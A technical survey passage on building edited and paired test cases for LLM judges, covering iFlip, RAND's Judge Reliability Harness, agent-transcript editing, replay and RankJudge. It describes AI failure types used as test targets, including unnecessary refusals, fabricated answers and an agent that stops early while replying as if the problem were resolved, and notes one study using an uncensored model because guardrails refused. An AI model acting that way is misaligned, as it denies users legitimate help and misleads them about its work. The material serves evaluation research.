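FIZLE and FLARE produce one edit and stop, whether or not it worked. iFlip, which Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) present in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, adds a loop:

1. The generator writes an edit that should earn the target label.
2. A classifier labels the edit. If it returns the target label, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise the generator receives its failed edit with some feedback and tries again, up to five times.

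The feedback can be the classifier's confidence in its verdict, a list of the words that most influenced the verdict, or a written critique by a language model. On average, iFlip changed the classifier's verdict 78.8% more often, in relative terms, than three earlier methods, while similarity to the original was 4.95% lower. The drop in similarity was larger on some tasks, such as changing a news article's topic from sport to business, which requires changing more than a few words. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and written critiques as feedback, iFlip changed the verdict on 90.0% of news articles with a similarity of 0.53, compared with 41.6% and 0.71 for one-step FIZLE.

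Most of the gain seems to come from retrying and from stopping once an edit succeeds. Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the loop separately with a small generator, OLMo2-7B. Averaged over the four tasks, one-step FIZLE changed 40% of verdicts. The loop changed 75% without any feedback, 78% with written critiques, and 80% with feedback that pointed to randomly chosen words. When the loop with critiques continued after a success, the rate fell to 62% because later rewrites undid successful edits. A tester with a limited budget could start with plain retries and add critiques only if too many edits still fail.

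The classifier in iFlip is the model that the edits are meant to explain. A label-flip test needs a separate verifier that applies the written criterion, because the evaluator under test would pass only the edits that reversed its own verdict. Even then, the loop will pass any edit that the verifier wrongly judges to have flipped the label, and each additional attempt is another chance for that error. In iFlip's results, 90.0% of news edits changed the verdict of one classifier, BERT, but only 78.2% of the same edits changed the verdict of RoBERTa, a similar model. Some of the edits apparently depended on quirks of BERT.

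### Asking for the smallest possible edit

All these methods have to balance the size of the edit against its chance of success. It is hard to measure how far an edit overshoots in ordinary text, because nobody can list every possible edit to find the smallest one that works. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using tables small enough to list every case. One table has all 1,920 combinations of 80 ages and 24 levels of education, and a model predicts whether each person earns more than $50,000. The others concern house prices (1,600 combinations of size, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors) and heart disease (1,936 combinations of age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol).

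Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3, first made a prediction for every case. Each model then revised each case so that its own prediction would have been the opposite. Since the predictions for the whole table were already known, the researchers could look up whether the revision worked and which working revision was closest to the original. They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which for *p* features is

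*d*(*z*, *z′*) = (1/*p*) Σₖ |*z*ₖ − *z′*ₖ| / rangeₖ

so that changing one of two features by half its range gives a distance of 0.25. The *excess distance* is the distance to the model's revision minus the distance to the closest revision that would have worked. The models did the task twice, once with no mention of size and once with an instruction to make the smallest change needed, landing "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". These are the averages for the seven models, with excess distance counted only for revisions that worked:

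| Table | No size limit: predictions reversed | No size limit: excess distance | Smallest change: predictions reversed | Smallest change: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

Without a size limit, the models nearly always flipped the label, but they changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1,500,000, it chose the largest house in the table 46% of the time. When told to make the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to flip the label. They found the exact smallest working revision in 2.9% of cases without the instruction and 14.9% with it. On Llama 3.3 70B, twenty rewordings of each prompt made little difference.

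The models failed because they had trouble predicting their own answers, not because of their arithmetic. Given four candidates, o3 picked the closest one by Gower's distance in all 1,000 trials. In 30 reasoning traces that Mayne and colleagues read, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but never tried to predict its own answer for the revised house. A six-step plan that required such predictions raised the model's success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

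That difficulty should matter much less for quality labels. o3 had to predict the house size at which its own answer would change, and the prompt didn't contain that information. A generator working from a written criterion can read where the boundary lies. If the criterion requires a full refund, half a refund fails it, whatever the generator might have predicted. The results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues fit this explanation, since their minimal edits spoiled technical answers, where one wrong fact is enough to make the answer bad, far more reliably than creative writing. Criteria such as empathy or helpfulness are more like the tables, because the generator has to guess where annotators draw an unwritten boundary.

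The instruction should ask for the smallest edit that makes the new label clear, since a borderline edit tends to cause disagreement among the people who check it. Having the generator write several candidates of different sizes is also safer, because a program can then measure each one's distance from the original and the tester can keep the smallest edit that passes the checks. Another option is to drop the requirement for a small edit and write both versions of a conversation from scratch as a matched pair.

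### A billing conversation edited in both directions

Suppose a customer writes to a phone company: "You charged me $30 twice in March. Please give me one of the payments back." The conversation ends with the assistant's reply. The following prompt combines the decisions above with FIZLE's list of words:

> Edit one reply in a customer-support conversation so that its label changes from CURRENT LABEL to TARGET LABEL.
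>
> A reply is "resolved" if it commits the company to returning the whole overcharge and leaves the customer nothing more to do. Any other reply is "unresolved". This includes a reply that returns part of the money, promises only to look into the problem, or asks the customer to take another step. Speed and politeness do not affect the label.
>
> First list the words in the reply that give it its current label. If you think the current label is wrong, stop and explain why.
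>
> Then rewrite the reply, changing as few of those words as possible. The new label must be clear to a careful reader who has these definitions.
>
> Keep the same tone, and stay within three words of the original length. Do not add or remove apologies, greetings or thanks. Do not hint that anything is wrong with the reply. Do not change any other message, and make sure the new reply does not misstate what the customer wrote.
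>
> Conversation: CONVERSATION
>
> Reply to edit: REPLY

Here are two possible originals, one with each label, and three edits a generator might return for each. The distances are in words and cover only the reply.

| Version | Reply | Correct label | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "I can see both charges. I have refunded $30 to your card, and it should arrive within five days." | Resolved | – |
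| Failed edit | "I can see both charges. I have refunded $30 to your card, and it should arrive within five weeks." | Resolved | 1/19 = 0.05 |
| Oversized edit | "I am so sorry, but unfortunately I cannot refund either charge. Please call our billing team, who may be able to help." | Unresolved | 20/22 = 0.91 |
| Good edit | "I can see both charges. I have refunded $15 to your card, and it should arrive within five days." | Unresolved | 1/19 = 0.05 |
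| Original | "I can see both charges. I have reported the second one to our billing team, and they may contact you within five days." | Unresolved | – |
| Failed edit | "I can see both charges. I have reported the second one to our billing team, and they will contact you within five days." | Unresolved | 1/23 = 0.04 |
| Oversized edit | "Good news! I have refunded the second charge in full, and as an apology I have also taken $10 off your next bill. Thank you so much for your patience!" | Resolved | 28/30 = 0.93 |
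| Good edit | "I can see both charges. I have reported the second one to our billing team, and they will refund it within five days." | Resolved | 3/23 = 0.13 |

In the first group, the failed edit and the good edit each change one word, so their distances are identical. The failed edit makes the customer wait five weeks for a refund, which is annoying, but the definition excludes speed. The good edit refunds half the money, leaving the customer $15 short, and an evaluator has to compare the reply with the customer's message to notice. The failed edit in the second group makes a promise firmer without promising any money. Strongly demanding a small edit encourages this kind of mistake.

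Both oversized edits reverse the label, so a check of the label alone would accept them. But an evaluator could label them correctly just by reacting to "so sorry" or "Good news!". Both break the rules on tone and apologies, and the second is also well over the length limit. A program can enforce the length limit and search for a list of forbidden phrases before anyone reads the edits.

The denominator also matters, because distances are comparable only when they cover the same part of the conversation. If the tester counted the customer's 15 words as well, the first oversized edit would score 20/37 = 0.54 instead of 0.91, and in a longer conversation it would look tiny.

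In a loop like iFlip's, the verifier would return the first failed edit with a reason, such as "the refund is slower but still complete", and the generator would try again. Once a person has confirmed that the failed edit's label is still "resolved", it can serve as a demanding label-preserving edit, because it makes the reply worse in a way that the criterion excludes.

### Replies that reuse the conversation's words

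An older way to write hard negative examples is to reuse the conversation's words in an irrelevant reply. In 2022, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-3 two examples written by people, followed by the instruction "Create five irrelevant responses containing keywords of the given dialogue context". For the billing conversation, this might produce "I went back to the gym twice in March, and one visit cost $30." The reply reuses seven of the customer's words, but its distance from the refund reply is 17/19 = 0.89.

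When Lee and colleagues replaced "irrelevant" with "negative" in that prompt, GPT-3 wrote replies with negative emotions. Asking for a "bad" or "negative" support reply risks the same result, which is another reason to describe the failure itself, such as a refund that is too small.

Human annotators checked 500 of GPT-3's replies. They judged 52.2% to be hard negatives and 43.6% to be no more confusing than a randomly chosen reply. The other 4.2% were suitable replies, compared with 1.4% of the replies people wrote for the same purpose. Generation cost about $0.03 per conversation, roughly a tenth of the cost of human writers.

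*SLIDE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 for the same task. For each conversation, GPT-4 wrote five suitable replies and five irrelevant ones with overlapping words. In one example, two people are discussing *Black Panther*, which one of them calls among the best films of 2018. The irrelevant reply is about one of the best pizzas the speaker had in 2018. Language models could already reject such replies easily. On a similar collection written by people, GPT-4 rejected 97.4% of the irrelevant replies but accepted only 80.4% of the suitable ones. A test made only of irrelevant replies would have missed GPT-4's larger weakness, rejecting suitable replies.

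*DRE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reuses this approach and describes a loop in which a language model checks both kinds of reply and GPT-4 writes new ones until they pass. Human annotators then examined 1,200 of the generated replies and found over 98% "appropriate for their contexts". That figure is hard to interpret, because half of the generated replies were supposed to be inappropriate. It probably means that the replies matched their intended type, but it doesn't show how many of the irrelevant ones a reader might accept. One published example is doubtful because the supposedly irrelevant reply would be normal in casual conversation. Two people are swapping surprising facts, including that art, music and poetry were once Olympic sports, and the reply is a question about whether the other person knew that many famous musicians started out in gospel choirs.

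Zhao and colleagues had native speakers revise the replies used to test evaluators so that they were more fluent and natural, which removes some traces of GPT-4's style. This step would also suit label-flipped edits. Annotators scored the replies only after the revision. The order is important because a reviser who smooths out an awkward sentence can easily correct the error that the generator put there.

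## Editing long agent transcripts

In the billing conversation, changing one word in one reply flipped the label. An agent transcript is harder to edit because several messages may repeat the fact that determines the label.

### Why one changed message is often not enough

Suppose a customer returns an $80 order, and the shop's rules deduct a $12 restocking fee. The agent checks how much it may refund, issues the refund and tells the customer. A generator has to turn this correct run into a failure by making the agent ignore the fee:

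| Message | Original | Only the refund call changed | Every affected message changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the eligibility check | Refund of $68 allowed | Refund of $68 allowed | Refund of $68 allowed |
| Agent's refund call | $68 | $80 | $80 |
| Result of the refund call | $68 refunded | $68 refunded | $80 refunded |
| Agent's reply to the customer | "I have refunded $68." | "I have refunded $68." | "I have refunded $80." |

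In the version with one change, the refund call and its result disagree, so an evaluator could mark the transcript as a failure without checking the refund against the rules. In the last version, the only sign of failure is that the agent refunded more than the eligibility check allowed.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which tests LLM judges on a simulated support desk, had the same problem. A scripted agent always followed the correct procedure, and a program then made 300 faulty runs, each with a single planted fault. The program reran the edited tool calls, so their results matched the calls. But in most of the faulty runs, the final reply still came from the correct run. In 75 of them, the reply gave the permitted amount, although the agent had refunded the full price. When a language model played the agent, all 20 of its refund replies gave the amount it had actually refunded,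 so the editing caused the mismatch.

That mismatch gave judges a second way to detect the fault. One judge that read every step flagged all 75 of these runs. It also flagged all 25 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check but the amounts matched, so it may not have relied on the mismatch.

Earlier messages can need editing too, because the step that carries out a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it, as Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay*. If an editor changes only the action, the agent's earlier reasoning will point to a different one. Corrupting a tool's result or removing a required argument from a call, as *BabelJudge* (2026) does, is easier, but it leaves a contradiction whenever a later message repeats the original value.

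### The harness's tests on single replies

The Judge Reliability Harness, which Dev and colleagues at the research organization RAND released in February 2026, can edit both single replies and whole transcripts. Its label-flip test for single replies keeps the topic and overall structure of the original. The label-preserving tests add blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, paraphrase the reply, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content. Another test shows the judge the same reply repeatedly. The harness scores a judge by the share of its verdicts that match the expected label.

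Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which newer models have since replaced. GPT-4o mini wrote the edits. Two of the benchmarks concern harmful content: HarmBench and FORTRESS, which covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety. These are the average scores of the four judges:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
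| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| Extra blank lines | 72.5% | 61.7% |
| Extra spaces | 82.5% | 55.0% |
| Indented lines | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | – |
| Same reply, repeated | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The four judges averaged 50% on the FORTRESS label flips, the score expected from guessing, but each judge saw only ten flipped replies. The published mean, range and standard deviation imply that the judges labeled 3, 5, 5 and 7 replies correctly. The 95% confidence intervals for the worst and best scores overlap, at about 11% to 60% and 40% to 89%. The paper also gives a sample of ten for HarmBench, but scores such as 53.33% are impossible with ten items. They fit a sample of fifteen, with the judges getting 8, 9, 9 and 12 right.

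Weak edits could explain some of the errors. According to RAND's *Reliability Tests*, a page of the software's documentation, the generator is instructed to flip a label by inverting the reply's factual claims without adding disclaimers. This may not reverse a label about harm. If a reply explains how to forge a signature, inverting its facts makes the advice useless, but the reply is still an attempt to help with forgery. Changing a refusal from "I can't help with that" to "I can help with that" produces an offer with no harmful content. A judge that kept its verdict in either case might be right, but the harness would record an error.

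Gemini 3 Pro checked these edits, except when it returned a safety error. In those cases, GPT-4o mini checked its own edits. People then reviewed the edits and found nothing to change, which is evidence in their favor, though the paper doesn't report how many people reviewed each one. The formatting tests are easier to interpret because a few blank lines cannot change whether a reply is harmful.

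Some of the judges' errors may be unrelated to the edits. On HarmBench, the judges scored 68.2% on unchanged replies, only five points above their label-flip score. If the harness compares those verdicts with the recorded labels, as it does in the other tests, the judges were wrong almost as often on unchanged replies as on edited ones. Mohammadi shows how misleading a score can be without a comparison to unedited examples. For four types of fault, a judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. None of those faults changed the reply, so the judge did not detect them, and it flagged the correct versions of the same runs exactly as often.

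### Planning and making several edits

For transcripts, the harness divides the generator's work among several language-model prompts. RAND's *Agentic Mode Guide* describes the sequence:

1. The software loads the transcript and the rubric. Optional scripts can first delete messages or remove the output of tools.
2. A planner reads the rubric and the agent's own messages. It writes a short statement of the overall change, followed by an ordered list of messages to edit. The software discards any step that targets a message by the user or a tool.
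3. An editor rewrites the listed messages one at a time. For each, it receives the rubric, the plan, the edits so far and a summary of the conversation.
4. A summarizer updates that summary after each edit and marks the messages that have changed.
5. An optional verifier checks whether the finished transcript now passes or fails the rubric as intended.

The plan and the running summary address the main difficulty of editing a long transcript. In the refund example, the planner could list both the agent's message deciding on an amount and its final reply, and the summary would include the first change when the editor made the second.

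However, the software edits only the agent's messages, so the tool's result would still show a refund of $68, contradicting the edited messages. The pipeline is therefore safest with failures that leave every tool result true, such as an agent misreporting what it found or agreeing to a request it should refuse. Deleting the tool results would remove the contradiction, but it would also remove evidence that the evaluator would normally have.

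Two other features could cause inconsistencies. The summary has a maximum length, so for a very long transcript it may omit a detail that the editor's new message contradicts. And if the editor fails to produce a message, the loop stops immediately, which could leave the rest of the plan undone.

### What the reviewers had to repair

A person can review each transcript before any judge scores it. The review screen shows the original benchmark item at the top. Below it, the transcript appears on the left with the edits marked in red and green, and the edited version appears on the right in an editable text box. The reviewer accepts or rejects the transcript with buttons at the bottom. Marking the edits saves reading time, but it also draws attention away from unchanged messages that may now contradict the edited ones.

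Dev and colleagues used this screen on transcripts from AgentHarm, two from each of its eight categories of harmful request. In one test, GPT-4o edited the transcripts to fail the rubric, and reviewers had to change at least one message in 14 of the 16. In the other, GPT-4o edited transcripts to pass, and reviewers changed only 2 of 16.

Dev and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GPT-4o's safety guardrails, which limited what it would write. This is plausible, and other researchers have had the same trouble. *UniGuard* (2026) used an uncensored model to write unsafe agent transcripts because it would not refuse.

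But the two tests also require different amounts of editing. The paper describes the second test as steering transcripts towards satisfying the rubric, but RAND's guide says the software can leave a transcript unchanged if the verifier confirms that it already does. Reviewers would find fewer mistakes in transcripts that GPT-4o had hardly edited. A fairer test of the guardrail explanation would have a model without such guardrails degrade the same 16 transcripts.

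Reviewers had changed 14 of the 16 degraded transcripts, so the judges were mostly reading joint work by GPT-4o and the reviewers. The judges' scores are therefore weak evidence of how the pipeline would perform without review. A tester who wants to evaluate harmful behavior at scale would need to plan for human editing or find a generator whose transcripts don't need it.

### Sixteen transcripts cannot rank four judges

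Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the AgentHarm tests because Sonnet's written reasoning often disagreed with the score it returned. The table gives the number of correct verdicts, with 95% confidence intervals calculated by the Wilson method:

| Judge | Degraded transcripts failed, of 16 | 95% interval | "Improved" transcripts passed, of 16 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 (87.5%) | 64–97% | 15 (93.75%) | 72–99% |
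| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 (87.5%) | 64–97% | 15 (93.75%) | 72–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 (87.5%) | 64–97% | 12 (75%) | 51–90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 (68.75%) | 44–86% | 15 (93.75%) | 72–99% |

Opus missed three more degraded transcripts than the other judges, which is weak evidence that it is worse at spotting them. All the judges read the same 16 transcripts, so comparing their errors on each transcript is more sensitive than comparing their intervals. The evidence against Opus would be strongest if its five errors included both of another judge's errors, leaving three transcripts on which only Opus was wrong. Even then, if the two judges were equally good, all three disagreements would favor the same judge a quarter of the time.

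Dev and colleagues suggest that Opus tends to miss subtle violations while Gemini tends to flag transcripts that have been corrected. Opus made five errors on one set and one on the other. If it were equally accurate on both, a split at least this uneven would occur about 17% of the time. Gemini made two errors on the first set and four on the second, and the corresponding figure is about 65%. These tendencies are worth testing on more transcripts, but 16 of each kind are too few to establish them.

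The paper also argues that a cheap model can match expensive ones, since Llama 4 Maverick tied with GPT-4o at a fraction of the cost. Both judged 29 of 32 transcripts correctly (90.6%), which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to 97%. A combination of three judges also scored 90.6%.

RAND recommends the passing transcripts for measuring false alarms, and they suit that purpose whether or not anyone has edited them. But testing whether a judge notices that an agent has fixed a mistake would require transcripts that originally failed, paired with versions in which the failure is gone.

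In their conference abstract, Dev and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. Their main conclusion, that no judge was reliable in every setting, is safer than any ranking of the judges. Outside AgentHarm, the best average was Llama 4 Maverick's 78.75% across the FORTRESS tests, which still leaves many verdicts that differ from the expected label.

### Running the agent again after a change

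Making the change while the agent is working also keeps later messages consistent. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a program intercepts the agent's first tool call and replaces one important value with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The agent then continues from what the tool actually returns for the wrong value. *Who&When Pro*, a benchmark for finding the causes of agent failures, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then introducing a fault.

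In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead changed the agent's instructions. Before simulating each customer-service conversation, they replaced 30% of the steps in the agent's workflow with rules that conflict with the company's real guidelines. The agent broke the guidelines by following its instructions, and the user's later messages responded to what it had done. The program tracked which rule governed each turn, so it could label the violations automatically. The resulting 318 conversations average 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations.

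Judges given only the real guidelines often made mistakes on these conversations. Across three industries, GPT-5 identified the relevant guideline and correctly found no violation in about 92% to 93% of compliant turns, but it caught only 78% to 84% of violations. It labeled every turn correctly in 28% to 47% of conversations. Gemini 3 Pro did better, catching 91% to 95% of violations and labeling every turn correctly in 49% to 57% of conversations.

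Yang and colleagues made the test hard on purpose by keeping an altered rule only if a judge had missed the violation it caused. This filter can also keep alterations that cause no violation, since a judge would correctly pass those. A second judge reduced this risk by checking that the agent's behavior had changed, but changed behavior can still comply with the guideline.

If the agent continues from the changed step, it may notice the wrong result and recover, in which case the label does not flip. The two versions also differ more and more from there on, so the evaluator could be reacting to any of the later differences.

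Replay can go wrong in less visible ways. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and restored it from identical copies. The tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. The restored runs differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher one, because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. Saving that position removed every difference. The final outcome was the same in all the runs, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

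Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that explaining an agent's failure requires running it again, because editing a transcript cannot show what the agent would have done. They also warn against showing an agent an edited history while its environment still reflects the original events. A label-flip test checks only the evaluator, which sees only the transcript, so a written edit is enough if the transcript is coherent and its new label is correct. Running the tools again still helps get their results right.

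Neither method guarantees realistic failures. When Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk for 60 episodes, a rule checker found problems in 13, all cases of stopping too early. A step-by-step judge flagged 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order, stopped, and sent a reply that sounded as if the problem had been resolved. The fault-planting program never produced that kind of failure.

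### Replacing messages with neutral text

Before editing a long conversation, a tester needs to know which messages its label depends on. Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, looked for the user messages that lead a chatbot to give an unsafe reply. Their September 2026 method works as follows:

1. A judge finds the first clearly unsafe reply in the conversation.
2. A program replaces one of the user's messages, or part of one, with neutral text from a fixed list. One replacement is "Can you summarize the main points we have discussed so far?"
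3. The chatbot writes its replies again, while the user's other messages stay the same.
4. The judge scores the new conversation from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe).

The effect of the replacement is the drop in the unsafe score:

Δ = *s*(original) − *s*(replaced)

A drop of at least 0.40 counts as strong evidence that the message mattered, and a drop from 0.25 up to 0.40 as weak evidence. To guard against faulty replay, the program also replays the conversation with nothing replaced and discards the trial unless the result matches the stored conversation exactly.

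Fixed text avoids some of the harness's difficulties because it doesn't depend on a generator that might refuse, and every replacement has the same plain style. It can still make a conversation incoherent, for example if the user's next message refers to the removed request.

Neutral replacement, however, measures something different from a label-flip test. The chatbot's replies change along with the user's message, so a new verdict of "safe" may be a correct judgment of a safer reply. Like explanatory counterfactuals, the method uses the judge's own score to determine whether a replacement worked, so it cannot reveal the judge's mistakes. Those mistakes may be common. When the chatbots regenerated their replies to 182 unedited test conversations, one judge labeled 99 of the final replies unsafe and another labeled only 51.

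Human checks suggest that the replacement test helps identify conversations that are truly unsafe. Both annotators confirmed the unsafe outcome in 84.2% of the conversations with strong evidence from a replacement, but in only 41.9% of those where the label was based on a language model's confirmation.

A changed verdict does not by itself show that particular words mattered, because deleting random words can also change it. Subramanian and colleagues trained a model to pick out the most important 15% of the user's words. Deleting those words and regenerating the replies made 84.3% of the unsafe final replies safe. Deleting the same number of random words made 49.5% safe according to one judge and 43.1% according to the other.

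A separate experiment left the chatbot's replies unchanged and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Deleting the chosen words still changed 50.6% of its unsafe verdicts to safe, while deleting random words changed 17.7%. This is closer to a test of the evaluator, but the correct label is uncertain. "Safe" was the wrong verdict if the conversation still contained a harmful reply, and someone would have to read the edited conversations to find out how often that happened.

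The method covers only the user's messages, but an agent may fail because of a misleading tool result or its own earlier plan. A tester could extend the method by replacing those messages too, rerunning the agent after each replacement, and giving the planner a list of the messages whose replacement changed the outcome.

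## Generating a matched pair instead of editing one conversation

An edited copy can give away the answer when a judge reads it next to the original. Many LLM judges use *pairwise comparison*, reading two conversations and choosing the better one. If a generator has only changed "$30" to "$15", the judge can find that difference and just decide which amount is right. Two real conversations differ in far more places, so success on the edited pair is weak evidence that the judge can compare whole conversations.

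Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *RankJudge*. They instead have a language model write two separate conversations about the same document, one of them with a single flaw.

### When a small edit is still the better test

The objection does not apply to evaluators that score one conversation at a time, like those in the booking study, because they cannot compare the two versions. The small edit is an advantage here, because if the verdict changes by more than it does between repeated runs, the edit must be the cause.

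Judges can also miss a small change when they see both versions. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since replaced, on answers with planted errors. With the best prompt for each format, it failed to prefer the original in 42% of pairs with a factual error, and failed to lower its score for 54% of answers with such errors when it scored them one at a time. For errors in long-form writing, it failed more often when comparing pairs (64%) than when scoring single answers (57%). It did better when the prompt presented the original as a reference answer, but it still gave a perfect score to 11% of the answers with a factual error and 26% of those with a long-form error.

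Pairwise comparison and single scoring each have weaknesses. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that about 35% of pairwise preferences reversed, but only 9% of absolute scores did, when irrelevant features that judges like were added. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a judge that used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses the same score 67% of the time. Direct comparison recovered differences that the tied scores had hidden. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), which tested evaluators that also read images, found that single scoring was the steadiest under harmless changes, but the evaluators often mentioned an error without lowering the score.

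### How RankJudge builds a pair

Tang and colleagues, most of them at the Toronto AI lab Layer 6, released RankJudge in May 2026. Its conversations are about machine-learning papers, biomedical research and the annual reports of large US companies. GPT-5.5 wrote 400 pairs for each subject.

For each pair, a program draws one of seven failure types and one of seven user styles, such as a skeptic who asks for evidence or a misinformed user who states wrong facts. The researchers took the first failure types from earlier work. Gemini 3.1 Pro then applied the list to existing conversations to look for gaps, and the researchers approved each addition.

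| Failure type | What the assistant does in the flawed turn | What it does in the better conversation | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Quietly changes an earlier claim | Keeps its claims consistent, or explains the change | 88 of 132 |
| Evasion | Gives details but avoids the main point | Answers with the exact figures and terms | 108 of 165 |
| Disorganized answer | Buries the correct answer among side points | Leads with the key point | 30 of 174 |
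| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer missing from the document | Admits that the document does not cover it | 104 of 180 |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a direction the user gave earlier | Keeps following the direction | 79 of 147 |
| No clarification | Guesses what an ambiguous question means | Asks the user what they mean | 103 of 231 |
| Unnecessary refusal | Declines a question the document answers | Answers it | 140 of 171 |

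Before writing each conversation, GPT-5.5 plans what the user will ask in each turn and which part of the document the assistant will use. For the worse conversation, it also plans which turn will be flawed and how the flaw will appear. The flawed answer has to match the others in tone and length, and it must not mention the flaw.

The assistant in the better conversation faces the same kind of difficulty as the one in the worse conversation. If the worse assistant invents an answer to a question that the document does not cover, the user in the better conversation also asks an uncovered question, and the better assistant admits that the document does not answer it. Otherwise a judge could pick the worse conversation just by noticing which one contained a difficult question.

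One published pair concerns a paper on image-generating networks. The paper's method uses flags to select which parts of the system to update for each training example. In both conversations, the user asks whether the system learns these flags. The better assistant correctly answers that the system does not learn them by backpropagation, the usual training method. The worse assistant explains what the flags do, but claims one cannot tell from the material whether backpropagation includes them.

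Because the conversations are written separately, the two users then ask about different things, and the better assistant's last answer is about twice as long as the other's. A judge that scores detailed answers higher could therefore choose the right conversation without detecting the refusal.

The scoring rule limits this problem by giving a judge credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the flawed turn and the failure type. In a three-turn conversation, a random guess has a 1 in 42 chance (2 × 3 × 7) of getting all three right. However, the prompt includes definitions of the seven failure types and the fact that the worse conversation has exactly one flawed answer. A judge in ordinary use doesn't have this information, and both conversations may be flawed, or neither may be.

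### From 1,200 pairs to 652

GPT-5.5 was also the verifier, so a misunderstanding of a failure type could survive both writing and checking. It knew the intended labels and made three checks:

1. *Coherence.* It reads the plans and rejects impossible combinations, such as a user who asks only precise questions paired with a failure to clarify.
2. *Adherence.* It reads the finished conversations and checks that the users kept to their style, that the better assistant behaved well throughout, and that the flaw appears only in the chosen turn.
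3. *Grounding.* It lists the factual claims in the assistants' answers and looks for support in the document. It skips the flawed turn, so this check would not catch a second, unplanned error there.

Three further filters use the judges' results and a human review:

| Step | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | – | 1,200 |
| Coherence check | 6 | 1,194 |
| Adherence check | 163 | 1,031 |
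| Grounding check | 210 | 821 |
| All judges right, or all wrong | 118 | 703 |
| Human reviewers found a problem | 17 | 686 |
| Hardest 5% | 34 | 652 |

Disorganized answers account for 130 of the 163 pairs that failed the adherence check. The generator had to present the same correct facts in a worse order, and the result was often still clear. When it muddled the answer too much, it tended to drop or distort a fact, which made the flaw a different type.

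The 118 unanimous pairs cannot help rank the judges, but a tester who wants to know how often an evaluator is right should still keep the pairs that every judge passed, because removing them lowers every judge's measured accuracy. A pair that every judge failed may have a wrong label or expose a weakness that all the judges share, so a person should read it before discarding it.

### Rating judges and pairs on one scale

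RankJudge rates judges with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns the results of matches into ratings. Each match sets a judge against a pair of conversations. The judge wins if its whole answer is correct, and otherwise the pair wins. If θⱼ is the strength of judge *j* and θ_q is the difficulty of pair *q*, then

P(*j* is correct on *q*) = θⱼ / (θⱼ + θ_q)

Tang and colleagues convert each strength to an Elo rating, the scale familiar from chess:

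*R* = 1500 + 400 log₁₀ θ

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 1959, so its strength is 10^(459/400) ≈ 14.0. The median pair with a missing clarification has a rating of 1525 and a strength of about 1.15. Gemini's predicted probability of getting such a pair right is therefore 14.0 / (14.0 + 1.15) ≈ 0.92. The same calculation gives about 0.01 for GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest judge, which has a rating of 762.

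When every judge sees every pair, these ratings put the judges in the same order as a simple count of correct answers. The rating model also rates the difficulty of each pair and can compare judges that saw different pairs. Ratings from a random 10% of the results ranked the judges almost as the full data did, with a rank correlation above 0.95 (1 means an identical order). The ratings depend on the judges and pairs in the pool, and Layer 6 AI's *RankJudge* page describes them as meaningful only as a ranking.

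### What the human audit found

The researchers reviewed 120 of the 703 pairs and found problems in 17. In some, the conversations did not match the intended label, for example because they contained a second flaw. In others, the flaw fitted more than one type. The 17 were concentrated among the pairs rated most difficult, so RankJudge drops the hardest 5%.

It is unclear how well the rate of 17 problematic pairs in 120 applies to the rest. According to the main text, the 120 pairs were a random sample, but according to the appendix, reviewers checked only pairs already suspected of being noisy. If the sample was random, the 583 unreviewed pairs would contain about 83 more problematic pairs. Even if all 34 pairs dropped for being the hardest were among them, about 49 would remain in the final 652, or 7.5%. If the reviewers focused on suspicious pairs, the true figure is probably lower.

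Each reviewer worked on separate pairs, so the audit did not measure whether reviewers agreed with each other. The review screen also displayed the intended label and every judge's answer, which may have influenced the reviewers' decisions.

Missing clarifications make up 11 of the 17 problem pairs and 23 of the 34 that the difficulty cut removed. People can reasonably disagree about whether a question is ambiguous enough to need clarifying, so these labels are hard to settle. But the cut removes questions based on the judges' failures, so it could discard a valid pair that exposes a common weakness.

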